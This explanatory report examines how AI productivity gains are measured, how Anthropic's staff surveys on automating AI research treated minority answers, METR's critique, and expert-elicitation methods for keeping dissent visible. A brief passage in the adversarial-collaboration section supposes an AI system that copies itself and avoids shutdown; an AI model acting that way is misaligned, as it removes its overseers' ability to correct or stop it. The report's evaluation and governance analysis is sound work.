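AI probably went from slowing some experienced developers down to speeding them up within about a year. It is much less certain whether they still overestimate how much it helps. In its 2026 survey of technical workers, METR says it knows of only one study, the 2025 trial, that compared self-reports with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure. The gap of about 40 points between the two therefore comes from 16 people using tools that are now old. It is a good reason to distrust self-reports, but an assessor can't correct a newer estimate by subtracting 40 points from it.

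### What "four times as productive" means

Even someone who judges time perfectly could give several answers to the question "how much more productive does AI make you?" METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing code changes. A document takes one hour with or without AI, but AI cuts the time for a code change from five hours to one. The engineer's daily output therefore goes from 4 documents and 0.8 code changes to 4 of each.

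METR values a day's output as the square root of documents times code changes, so the engineer needs both. Three reasonable measures of AI's benefit then give very different results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| How much faster the engineer could do the old day's work | 8 / 4.8 = 1.67× |
| How much more valuable the new day's output is | √16 / √3.2 = 2.24× |
| How much longer the new day's work would take without AI | 24 / 8 = 3× |

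People who think about their current tasks tend to give the last and largest number. But without AI, the engineer would never have spent 20 hours on four code changes. METR calls work that someone does only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". Such work can appear to save a huge amount of time even when it adds very little value.

METR (2026) analysed records of seven technical staff members' work with a coding agent and estimated that their AI-assisted tasks would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI. It regarded this as a rough upper limit on the real gain. In its later survey, METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work for only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

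This ambiguity makes the 4× gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview very hard to interpret. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, asks what question the staff answered, how long they spent on it, and whether Anthropic believes the number. In its system card, Anthropic says only that it asked staff for their gain compared with using no AI. METR describes the survey as a Slack poll of 130 people.

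On the most demanding reading, the 4× figure means that Anthropic would find AI as useful as having its staff work without AI but do everything, including meetings and thinking, at four times their normal speed. The Redwood Research post called this very unlikely and guessed, with low confidence, that the true figure was about 1.55×. If it were 4×, the post's forecast for when AI would automate coding would shorten from four years to roughly 1.3. The post argues that a number with such large implications should come with a clear definition, and preferably with surveys or interviews by an outside body.

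Redwood's writer also thought a gain of about 5× would be enough to double the pace of progress, far less than the roughly 40× that Anthropic's estimate implies. If Redwood is right, Anthropic could have understated how close it was to its threshold even if the survey it relied on overstated productivity.

Kwa started from Anthropic's report of an eightfold rise in merged code. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped only with coding. The simplest version of his calculation gives a gain of √8, or about 2.8×. But AI may use more lines to do the same thing. A very rough estimate from METR's 2025 trial is that it writes 1.83 times as much code. Correcting for this reduces the eightfold rise to about 4.4×, and a version of the model in which AI helps less with important code then gives a gain of 1.84× to 2.08×. Kwa also warns that researchers may be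 writing code of little use, and recalls colleagues who redid a project's entire statistical method for a single check. He still thinks about 2.5× is a reasonable central estimate for coding agents alone.

Redwood thinks the 4× figure is probably too high, but nobody has shown it to be wrong. It may be a fair estimate of how much longer people's current tasks would take without AI, which is an easier question. No one has published a trial conducted inside Anthropic, and both Redwood's guess and Kwa's estimate depend heavily on assumptions.

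### Why failures don't give an error rate

These cases don't show how often people overestimate AI, because nobody has counted the claims that held up. Overestimates are also easier to notice than underestimates. An executive's false announcement attracts a public correction, but when an engineer wrongly dismisses a model's idea, there may be no claim for anyone to check.

To estimate how often assessors err and in which direction, researchers would need to collect judgements before the answers were known and then check all of them, including the modest ones. Scored forecasts come closest to this, and in the AI Digest survey most of the forecasts that missed were too low.

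The developer trial also avoids much of the selection problem, because Becker and colleagues asked for forecasts before the work began and planned to measure the result whether or not it favoured AI. That makes it stronger evidence of a general tendency to overestimate AI than the Erdős episode, which people heard about because of the error. But the trial measured developers' beliefs about their own speed. An official deciding whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability makes a different kind of judgement, under different pressures, and may err in the other direction.

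## How Anthropic's staff surveys treated minority answers

Between November 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic surveyed small groups of its staff about three new models, to help decide whether any of them could automate AI research. In each survey, a few people thought the model was at or near that level. Anthropic treated these minority assessments differently each time. In the second survey, the result no longer included them after Anthropic contacted the people who had given them.

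| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2025 | February 2026 | April 2026 |
| People asked | 18, mostly heavy users | 16, in a mix of roles | 18 |
| First answers at or near the level | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Follow-up | None reported | With those 5 only | None |
| Reported result | 0 of 18 | 0 of 16 | 1 of 18 now, 4 at a 50% chance within three months |

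### The threshold behind the question

When Anthropic assessed the first two models, its policy contained a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would reach if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic described this as a very high bar because such a researcher has to stay on course for weeks and work well with colleagues, as well as finish short tasks.

If a model reached the threshold, Anthropic had to keep it under a security standard that was already in place and write an argument that the risk from any misaligned goals in the model was acceptable. When it released Opus 4.5, the company promised to write that argument for every later model that was clearly more capable, so it prepared one for Opus 4.6 regardless of how staff answered. Because a "yes" on whether the model had reached the threshold would have changed few safeguards, Anthropic had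 less reason to want a "no" than outsiders might assume.

### Opus 4.5 and its heavy users

For its survey on Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited mainly from the 30 employees who used Claude Code, its coding agent, the most. The 18 participants each spent more than two hours testing the model on their own research tasks and kept notes and transcripts. They then estimated how much more productive the model made them and answered a direct question about whether it could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher.

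Anthropic said it would rule the capability out if fewer than half of the participants said yes and the median productivity estimate was below 3×. Nobody said yes, and the median estimate was 2×, a 100% gain. Two people called the model a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with what Anthropic described as meaningful caveats. Anthropic reported their view in the same paragraph as the finding that nobody said yes.

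The rule was weak because a majority vote is a poor way to rule out a danger. Eight of the 18 respondents could have said yes without breaking the first condition. If eight of the company's most experienced users thought a model could do a junior researcher's whole job, there would be a substantial chance that it could, even though ten of their colleagues disagreed.

### Opus 4.6, from five answers to none

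Heavy users know a model best, but their work may be unusually easy to automate. Anthropic's survey for Opus 4.6 therefore included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. The company also changed the question to whether the model was more than 50% likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, a grade Anthropic calls L4, within three months. It told respondents to assume improvements to the model's tools and scaffolding, the software that surrounds it.

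Eleven of the 16 said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Several of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help, or that it had hardly raised their own productivity. Anthropic contacted all five to clarify their views but did not contact any of the eleven. It wrote that each of the five had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or took a more pessimistic view on reflection.

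Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 respondents believed the model could become such a replacement within three months. Anthropic based its finding that Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold primarily on this survey, although it called the case "more tenuous than for any previous model".

The system card for Opus 4.6 describes both the first answers and the follow-up. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated the same month, did not mention the five answers or the follow-up when first published. It stated that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined" and referred readers to the system card.

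METR later learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but then the person's answer should be counted as missing rather than negative. METR thought an accurate summary would be that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer the question.

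Anthropic did not need the count of zero to support its conclusion. Five of the 16 first answers were positive, which is less than half, and the median productivity gain was again 100%, so the first answers would have passed the rule Anthropic had used for Opus 4.5. It set no fixed rule for Opus 4.6, but wrote that a model at the threshold should get many positive answers across most or all of the company's technical domains. Five of 16 would probably have fallen short of that too. The Risk Report's claim was even easier to defend, because it was only that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating all research in a whole field. Anthropic could have published the first answers there without changing its conclusion.

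The five respondents and the eleven who answered differently may not have disagreed. According to the system card, each person judged whether the model could do the work of an entry-level researcher "in their domain". Someone who writes self-contained data-processing code and someone who maintains a large, fragile training system could truthfully give opposite answers. If so, the five answers were useful information about which jobs AI would take over first, and reporting a count of zero omits that information.

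### Mythos Preview, with the first answers left alone

Two months later, one of the 18 people surveyed about Mythos Preview thought Anthropic already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave the model a 50% chance of becoming one after three months of scaffolding work. This time, Anthropic published the answers without following up with any respondents. It wrote that it suspected the numbers would fall after "a clarifying dialogue", as they had for Opus 4.6.

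The earlier follow-up only weakly supports that suspicion. Anthropic had spoken only to people who gave positive answers, so the number of positive answers could fall but not rise. Still, publishing the first answers along with the suspicion was a clear improvement, because readers could decide how far to discount those answers. METR had sent Anthropic a draft list of its disagreements with the Risk Report about two weeks earlier, but there is no evidence that this led to the change.

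The survey also mattered less by April. Under Anthropic's new policy, a model that could replace only entry-level researchers would not necessarily reach the threshold, and the Responsible Scaling Officer relied mainly on their own judgement to decide whether a model had reached it.

Anthropic's findings in June and November turned on other evidence, and neither shows whether the company was still asking staff the replacement question.

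### What METR criticised

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) appeared in May in two versions. One covers the Risk Report as it stood, and the other assumes corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR rated each problem it found. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the main conclusion, a significant issue added real uncertainty without changing it, and a critical issue would probably change it. These were its ratings for the survey:

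| Criticism | Rating |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)" | Significant |
| Staff may be poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant |
| The title, opening line and a table heading leaned towards "no" | Minor |
| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
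| Only 16 people took part | Minor |
| The Risk Report did not say that the question assumed only "modest" scaffolding improvements | Minor |

The missing answer and the word "modest" appear only in the first version, because METR expected Anthropic to correct both.

The survey's title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is the level of safeguards above the one Anthropic was using. In an opening line, Anthropic told staff that their answers were a main input on ruling ASL-4 "out or in". METR did not object to telling staff the purpose, but thought the title and opening could make them somewhat more likely to rule ASL-4 out. The table with the most important question had a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". That heading could easily anchor respondents, since they saw what the company expected before they answered.

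METR doubted staff judgement because the developers in its 2025 trial had overrated AI. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, the survey would have exaggerated the danger. METR especially doubted that people who had spent little time with a model could judge the most it could do. For example, in one task described in the system card, Opus 4.6 made a program 190 times as fast with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427 times as fast with an experimental one. A respondent who knew only the standard scaffold would have struggled to forecast what three months of improvements might do.

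METR also objected that the question covered only the replacement of researchers, because AI might speed up progress enormously without replacing them. People could still choose the direction of research while AI ran all the experiments, wrote all the code and analysed all the results. METR rated this gap in Anthropic's argument significant too, and it would remain even if every employee had answered the question perfectly.

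METR found no critical issues and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. However, it relied substantially on outside evidence. It had tested the model itself, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any field of science where that would be dangerous. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the evidence in the original Risk Report. It said it would also have asked for much more information, and would have rated some issues critical if the answers had not reassured it. The mild ratings therefore partly reflect what METR already knew about the model, and don't show that it approved of the survey.

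### What "0 of 16" can hide

Suppose all 16 people at one company give a model a 1% chance of replacing an entry-level researcher within three months, and all 16 at another give it 45%. (These numbers are invented.) If the lowest survey option is "under 50%", everyone chooses it, and both companies report 0 of 16 at 50% or higher. The first company could reasonably call the chance very low, but the second should be preparing for the threshold immediately.

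In the second example, eleven people give 2% and five give 60%. The table shows how the average changes after two kinds of follow-up. In the last row, the company asks everyone to think again, and three of the eleven realise they had set the bar too high.

| | The eleven | The five | Average | People above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | All 2% | All 60% | 20.1% | 5 of 16 |
| After follow-up with the five only | All 2% | All 10% | 4.5% | 0 of 16 |
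| After follow-up with everyone | Eight at 2%, three at 40% | All 10% | 11.6% | 0 of 16 |

Following up with only the five people reduces the average by more than three-quarters. Even if all five corrections were honest and accurate, 4.5% would still be too low, because nobody gave the eleven a chance to correct their answers. Nobody is above 50% in either of the last two rows, although the average in one is more than twice that in the other.

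The actual first answers for Opus 4.6 imply an average of at least about 16%, which is what it would be if the five each meant 50% and the eleven each meant 0%. The result Anthropic reported after the follow-up is compatible with any average from 0% to just under 50%. METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people enter any percentage.

A zero from 16 people is also weak evidence of what everyone else thought. If 17% of Anthropic's technical staff had thought a replacement likely, a random sample of 16 would have missed all of them about one time in 20. The sample wasn't random, and it covered several kinds of work, so only a few people represented each.

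### Correction or pressure

Anthropic had a good reason to go back to the five, because the question was easy to misread. Anthropic was asking about the whole job, done without help. Some respondents reported that Opus 4.6 had finished week-long entry-level tasks in less than a day with some hand-holding, and someone who had seen this could easily say yes with only such tasks in mind.

Later evidence also suggests that some of the five were wrong if they meant their answers literally. Two of 16 people thought Opus 4.6 could already replace an entry-level researcher, but only one of 18 thought so of Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. If the first answers about Opus 4.6 had been accurate, the count for Mythos Preview should have been much higher. However, the respondents may have been different people, and one or two people changing their minds would alter the comparison.

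METR looked for signs of pressure and reported no reason to think the follow-ups had pushed people strongly towards lower-risk answers, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It was concerned that employees may find it harder to give an alarming answer to a colleague in conversation than in a survey. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, raised a similar worry in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. He didn't expect the model to be dangerous, but he saw clear potential for groupthink and for professional and social pressure.

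Anthropic's explanation of the follow-up combines misunderstandings of the threshold with changes of opinion. A conversation can correct the mistake of someone who had a different threshold in mind. But if someone understood the question and became more pessimistic "upon reflection", the conversation changed their opinion, perhaps because they thought harder about the model's weaknesses or sensed which answer the company preferred. Anthropic did not say how many of the five were in each group, so readers can't tell how much of the change came from correcting misunderstandings.

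If as many as five of the 16 people misread the question, some of the other eleven probably did too. They could have imagined a senior researcher instead of a junior one, or ignored the three months of improvements. Anthropic used inconsistent answers as a reason to contact people who had said yes, and it could have checked the eleven in the same way. The highest productivity estimate in the survey was a gain of 700%, or eight times the usual output. If that came from someone who thought a replacement unlikely, Anthropic should have asked that person about it too.

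The follow-up was therefore reasonable in itself, and it probably corrected some real mistakes. Anthropic's one-sided choice of whom to contact is harder to defend, and so is its counting a missing answer as a "no".

Anthropic could help separate correction from pressure by sending all 16 people the same clarification of the question and asking them to answer again. If people had simply misread the question, some of the eleven should move up and some of the five should move down. Movement in only one direction would not prove pressure, since people may mostly misread a question in the same way, but readers could at least see the pattern.

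A neutral interviewer, from outside the company or with no part in the release decision, could hold the conversations without knowing each person's first answer. To test for pressure directly, Anthropic could randomly assign half of the staff to that interviewer and half to a colleague who works on the determination. If those who spoke to the colleague gave lower probabilities afterwards, social pressure would be a likely cause. With 16 people, such a difference could easily be due to chance, so Anthropic would need a larger group or combined results from several models.

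Wherever Anthropic cites the survey, it should also publish both rounds and say how many people changed their answers in each direction, and why. Outsiders could question the follow-up only because the Opus 4.6 system card disclosed part of this. Ó hÉigeartaigh warned against punishing the most transparent company for what it discloses. He wrote that if Anthropic stopped publishing such details, that would be a worse sign than the survey itself.

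## Ways of asking and combining that keep disagreement visible

Anthropic's follow-up with five of its staff was an informal way of having people reconsider a judgement. Researchers have developed more formal methods since the 1950s and tested some of them on questions with known answers. These methods differ a lot in what happens to a small minority who are right.

### Delphi and the pull of the median

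Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone. The organisers then send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, usually the median and the two quartiles, which mark off the middle half. The experts answer again, and after several rounds the organisers take the median as the group's answer.

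Anonymity in the Delphi method stops a senior or talkative person from dominating, but the method still pushes experts towards agreement. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) gave its aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts. In the version described in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967), the organisers invite anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half of answers to defend or reconsider it. Anthropic's follow-up also had the minority explain their answers, but Delphi does this with people on both sides of the median.

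In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) tested the procedure on university students with almanac questions, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. After one round of feedback, the group's median was more accurate on 89 questions, less accurate on 51 and unchanged on 80. Face-to-face discussion did no better. In one experiment, the questionnaire groups were more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion groups on 7, a difference that could be due to chance.

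Dalkey also found that students far from the median were the most likely to change their answers, and changed them the most. Being far from the true answer also made students change their answers, but this effect was much weaker. Suppose the true answer is 100, the median is 40, and two people answer 100 and 16. Both answers differ from the median by a factor of 2.5, so the feedback pulls both people towards 40 about equally, even though one of them was exactly right.

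The feedback still helped on average, because the students who kept their answers had been more accurate than those who changed them. But the answers converged more than the gain in accuracy justified, so for the same spread of answers, the group's error was larger after feedback than before. Agreement in the last round of a Delphi study is therefore weaker evidence than the same amount of agreement in the first.

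The students rarely had special knowledge, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about an expert who knows a decisive fact. Such an expert could try to persuade the group by giving reasons, but accuracy did not improve when Dalkey had students whose answers fell outside the middle half write down their reasons and passed these on to the group.

In *Delphi Assessment*, another RAND publication, Sackman (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted more rigorous questionnaires to replace it. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned* warns that even anonymous panellists may feel pressure to join the majority if they can see which way it leans.

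Asking for dissent can add to that pressure. In the last round of a Delphi study on sleep surgery, the organisers suggested that panellists check whether they were in the minority and asked them to explain their dissent. *Consensus Statements Among European Sleep Surgery Experts on Tongue, Hypopharynx, and Supraglottis* says this may have raised the level of consensus. With 12 panellists and a consensus threshold of 80%, a statement could count as consensus even if two panellists rejected it.

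Organisers can offset much of this by publishing more than the median. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three Delphi rounds in late 2025. For each risk in their field, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths). The risks from dangerous AI capabilities and from competition between developers had the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5, but the average probability of catastrophe by 2030 was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition. The severity averages alone would not have shown this difference, though it may not be real, since the 95% intervals overlap.

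An average distribution still doesn't show whether most experts gave a probability of about 20% or a fifth of them were nearly certain. Saeri and colleagues published the data, so readers can check.

The experts also rated how vulnerable different groups are to each risk, from 1 to 5. Saeri and colleagues counted an item as having consensus if at least 90% of its ratings were within one point of the median. This was true of 81% of the items with a median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), but only 14% of those with a median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). So for most items with a median of 3, more than one expert in ten had chosen a 1 or a 5. A reader could easily mistake such a median for agreement that the group is moderately vulnerable.

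Some organisers use Delphi to look for disagreement from the start. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports on a 2024 "policy Delphi" with 29 European experts, in which the organisers used the first round to find the AI governance questions on which the experts disagreed most.

### Discussion without a required consensus

The IDEA protocol keeps Delphi's private answers but drops the goal of consensus. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies it to the harm that AI systems of various capability levels might cause:

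1. Investigate: each expert studies the same material alone, makes a first estimate of every number in the risk model and writes down the reasons.
2. Discuss: the organisers collate the estimates and aim the discussion at the points of greatest disagreement.
3. Estimate: each expert privately answers again and is free to change nothing.
4. Aggregate: the organisers combine the second set of estimates.

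To reduce overconfidence, the organisers normally ask experts to estimate each quantity in four steps, giving the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how sure they are that the true value lies within their range.

A well-informed minority has a better chance of influencing the result under IDEA than under Delphi, because it can present its evidence and never has to give in. Dalkey's results are a reason for doubt, since neither discussion nor written reasons helped his students much. But *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to identify emerging issues, cites evidence that sharing information makes Delphi-style forecasts more accurate. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, by a team that helped to develop IDEA, cites the method's success in predicting which research findings will replicate. The difference may be that specialists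 who have seen different evidence have many more facts to share than students guessing how many telephones there are.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tried the method in natural resource management. They criticise how often people gather expert judgement by informal and largely untested means. A company that gathers judgements through conversations with its own staff is also using such means.

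IDEA keeps estimates anonymous but not the discussion, which would be a weakness inside a company. An employee who argues in front of colleagues that a model has reached a threshold gives up most of the protection that a private second answer offers.

Splitting the panel could at least reveal some of this pressure. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model* describes a study of a parasite that infects oysters, in which the organisers divided 18 experts into two similar groups because discussion works best with fewer than ten people. If a developer did the same and the estimates fell sharply in one group but hardly moved in the other, a persuasive or senior speaker might be the reason.

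### Weighting people by their record on known answers

The oyster experts also answered 15 calibration questions, to which the organisers knew the answers. The mathematician Roger Cooke's "classical model" uses such questions to give more weight to people who answer them well.

For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time, between the low and middle values 45% of the time, between the middle and high values 45% of the time, and above the high value 5% of the time. On 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would expect to see 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values in the four ranges. To measure how far the actual results depart from this, an analyst calculates

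departure = 2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

where N is the number of questions, s is the actual share of true values in a range, p is the expected share, and the sum covers all four ranges. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would depart at least this far by bad luck. The score falls steeply as an expert's misses increase, as the table shows for misses split evenly between too high and too low:

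| True values outside the expert's 90% range, out of 20 | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.000001 |

An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by a second score for how narrow their ranges are, so nobody can get a high weight just by giving very wide ranges. Organisers can also set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to anyone below it.

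Suppose nine of ten experts each miss 6 of the 20 calibration questions, the tenth misses 2, and all ten give equally narrow ranges. The tenth expert gets 51% of the total weight, more than the other nine together. No other method described here can give a lone dissenter so much weight. But a dissenter who is overconfident on the calibration questions gets almost no weight, even if that person is right about the question that matters. Luck also affects the weights, since a perfectly calibrated expert would miss four or more of the 20 about 13% of the time.

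The method depends on calibration questions that resemble the real question. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2022) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* that people turn to experts when data are absent or uninformative, which is also when good calibration questions are hard to write. The organisers of the oyster study needed two international specialists to help write theirs, and those two then couldn't join the panel. The workshop opened with a debate about whether the questions were fair.

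A developer could write calibration questions about test results its staff haven't seen, such as how many of 50 known bugs a new model found. But people who predict test results well may not be better at judging whether a model can replace a researcher. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence soon scored about the same on a year of forecasts as those who expected it later, so weights based on those scores would probably have left both groups with a similar say.

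### The answer that beats expectations

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose a method that needs no questions with known answers. Everyone answers the question and predicts how others will answer it. The organisers then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

Suppose 65% of a large group answer yes and 35% answer no. On average, the yes voters predict that 82% of people will say yes, and the no voters predict 62%. The average prediction for the whole group is 0.65 × 82% + 0.35 × 62%, which comes to 75% yes and 25% no. No got 35%, ten points more than predicted, so the method chooses no even though most of the group said yes.

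The method works if the people who are right know something that the others don't, and realise that the others don't know it. One test question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, because it is a large and famous city in that state, and they expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who knew that the capital is Harrisburg said no, but predicted that they would be outvoted because they could see why others would get it wrong. Both groups therefore predicted a large share of yes votes, and the actual share was smaller than they predicted.

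Asking people how confident they are can't replace the predictions. In the experiment, people who said yes about Philadelphia were roughly as confident as those who said no. Prelec and colleagues also proved that no rule based only on votes and confidence can always find the right answer. They constructed two questions that would draw identical votes and confidence from perfectly rational people, although the correct answer is yes to one and no to the other.

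They tested the method on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items with confidence ratings, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. It also made 22.2% fewer errors than a rule that picks the answer with the highest average confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant.

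The surprisingly popular method cut errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. On most of the general knowledge questions, people predicted that votes would split almost evenly, so their predictions rarely changed the result. The artworks are the best example of how the method can favor a correct minority. Professionals knew that few artworks sell for over $30,000, so most guessed low about any unfamiliar piece. For a work worth $100,000, a single professional had about a 30% chance of putting it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The method needed only about 25% of the votes to choose the high price.

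The method can't produce knowledge that nobody in the group has, and misleading evidence will distort its results. It can also fail when people misjudge their colleagues' views. If 20% of a company's engineers are very enthusiastic about AI and everyone assumes the figure is 10%, the enthusiasts' answer will be surprisingly popular whether or not it is correct. After a long discussion, people may predict the vote so accurately that no answer is surprisingly popular. People can also cheat by giving a falsely low prediction for the answer they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with payments that reward honest answers.

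The method is also less reliable with small panels. In the example above, yes would win 65% of the votes in a very large group. If 16 people drawn from that group voted, and their predictions still averaged 75%, the method would choose no 71% of the time, tie 16% of the time and wrongly choose yes 13% of the time. In simulations, Prelec and colleagues found good but imperfect results with small samples.

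In Anthropic's survey on Claude Opus 4.6, five of the 16 respondents (31%) initially said that the model was at or near the threshold. If the staff had expected fewer than 31% of their colleagues to say so, the method would have selected the five respondents' answer. But some of the five may have misread the question, in which case a misunderstanding would have become the group's answer. The method depends on everyone answering the same question, so an organiser would need to settle the definitions before anyone votes.

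### Opponents who look for a test together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and to identify evidence that would change their minds. They don't produce a group answer. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, after experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely at the end of the XPT.

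The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 who were sceptical. The concerned participants were experts recommended by the study's funder and the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, both groups read, debated online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

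The main question was whether AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Only part of this small change came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

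Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments doesn't explain the gap. The groups also agreed about much of the future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed human abilities, whether it would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond. Sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps.

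The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a fairly good crux, in which a person puts the risk at 25%. That estimate would fall to 6.2% if a particular event happened, which has a 20% chance, and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by probability, the two estimates average 25% (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%), so the person can't say in advance which way the estimate will move, but knows which event would change it.

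One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The concerned group would worry less if the answer were no, and the sceptics would worry more if it were yes. Yet the participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. General progress in AI capabilities and near-term economic effects did not seem to be strong cruxes. A better composite score would therefore have done little to reduce the disagreement between these two groups.

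*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. The institute's small shifts are therefore not unusual.

This process preserves minority views because nobody averages the two sides. But the organisers chose 11 people from each side, so the study doesn't show how common either view is. The process is useful for a disputed threshold because both sides commit to a test in advance. Anthropic's staff could have done this for Opus 4.6 by agreeing on a few week-long tasks that an entry-level researcher should be able to finish, and then giving them to the model.

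### What each average does to two dissenters

All these methods except adversarial collaboration end with someone combining the answers, and the choice of formula can hide a minority view that every earlier step preserved. Besides the median and the mean, analysts can use the geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, they convert each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiply the n odds together, take the nth root and convert the result back to a probability.

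The table shows what these formulas do with the answers of ten people, two of whom disagree with the rest:

| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight say 2%, two say 60% | 2% | 13.6% | 4.6% |
| Eight say 2%, two say 95% | 2% | 20.6% | 7.4% |
| Eight say 50%, two say 0.1% | 50% | 40.0% | 20.1% |

The median ignores the dissenters and would be 2% whether they said 3% or 95%. The mean responds strongly to people who see a danger that others don't, but much less to people who are almost sure there is none. The geometric mean of odds responds to confidence in either direction, so if eight people say 50% and two say 0.1%, the combined estimate is 20%. It is unusable if anyone answers exactly 0%, because a single zero makes the whole product zero.

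Accuracy gives little reason to prefer the median to the mean. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) compares them over more than ten thousand forecasting contests and finds the median more accurate 50.4% of the time. Those contests were about economic quantities, not the probability of a rare event, so they don't settle which is better for a capability threshold. But if the main worry is a danger that most people have overlooked, the median is a poor headline figure. The mean is better, though one confused person's extreme answer can distort it.

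No single number can replace the full set of answers. A mean of 13.6% could also come from ten people who all said 13.6%, and a company should respond differently to ten people who are moderately worried than to two who are seriously worried. A panel of ten or 16 people produces few enough answers that a report can print them all.

For quantities such as a productivity gain, it also helps to ask each person for a range, because people who agree on a best guess may still be very unsure of it. Dalkey had students give ranges and then added their individual distributions together. On average, the combined distribution was three times as wide as the spread of single best guesses.

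### What has been tried on AI

Delphi has the longest record on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a review of 13 Delphi studies from 2014 to 2024 on the future of AI, covering health care, manufacturing and general capability. The 2025 study by Saeri and colleagues had a much larger panel than most, but its experts judged the harm from broad types of risk, not whether a particular model had reached a particular level of capability. The IDEA trial on AI doesn't address that question either, because its experts assume a given level of capability and estimate what would follow from it.

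*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tries a cheaper version of Delphi that replaces the human experts with 50 copies of a small OpenAI model. Each copy plays one of 40 roles, such as a macroeconomist or a policy analyst. This is a poor way to find an informed minority, because the copies all have the same training and no private experience of the question.

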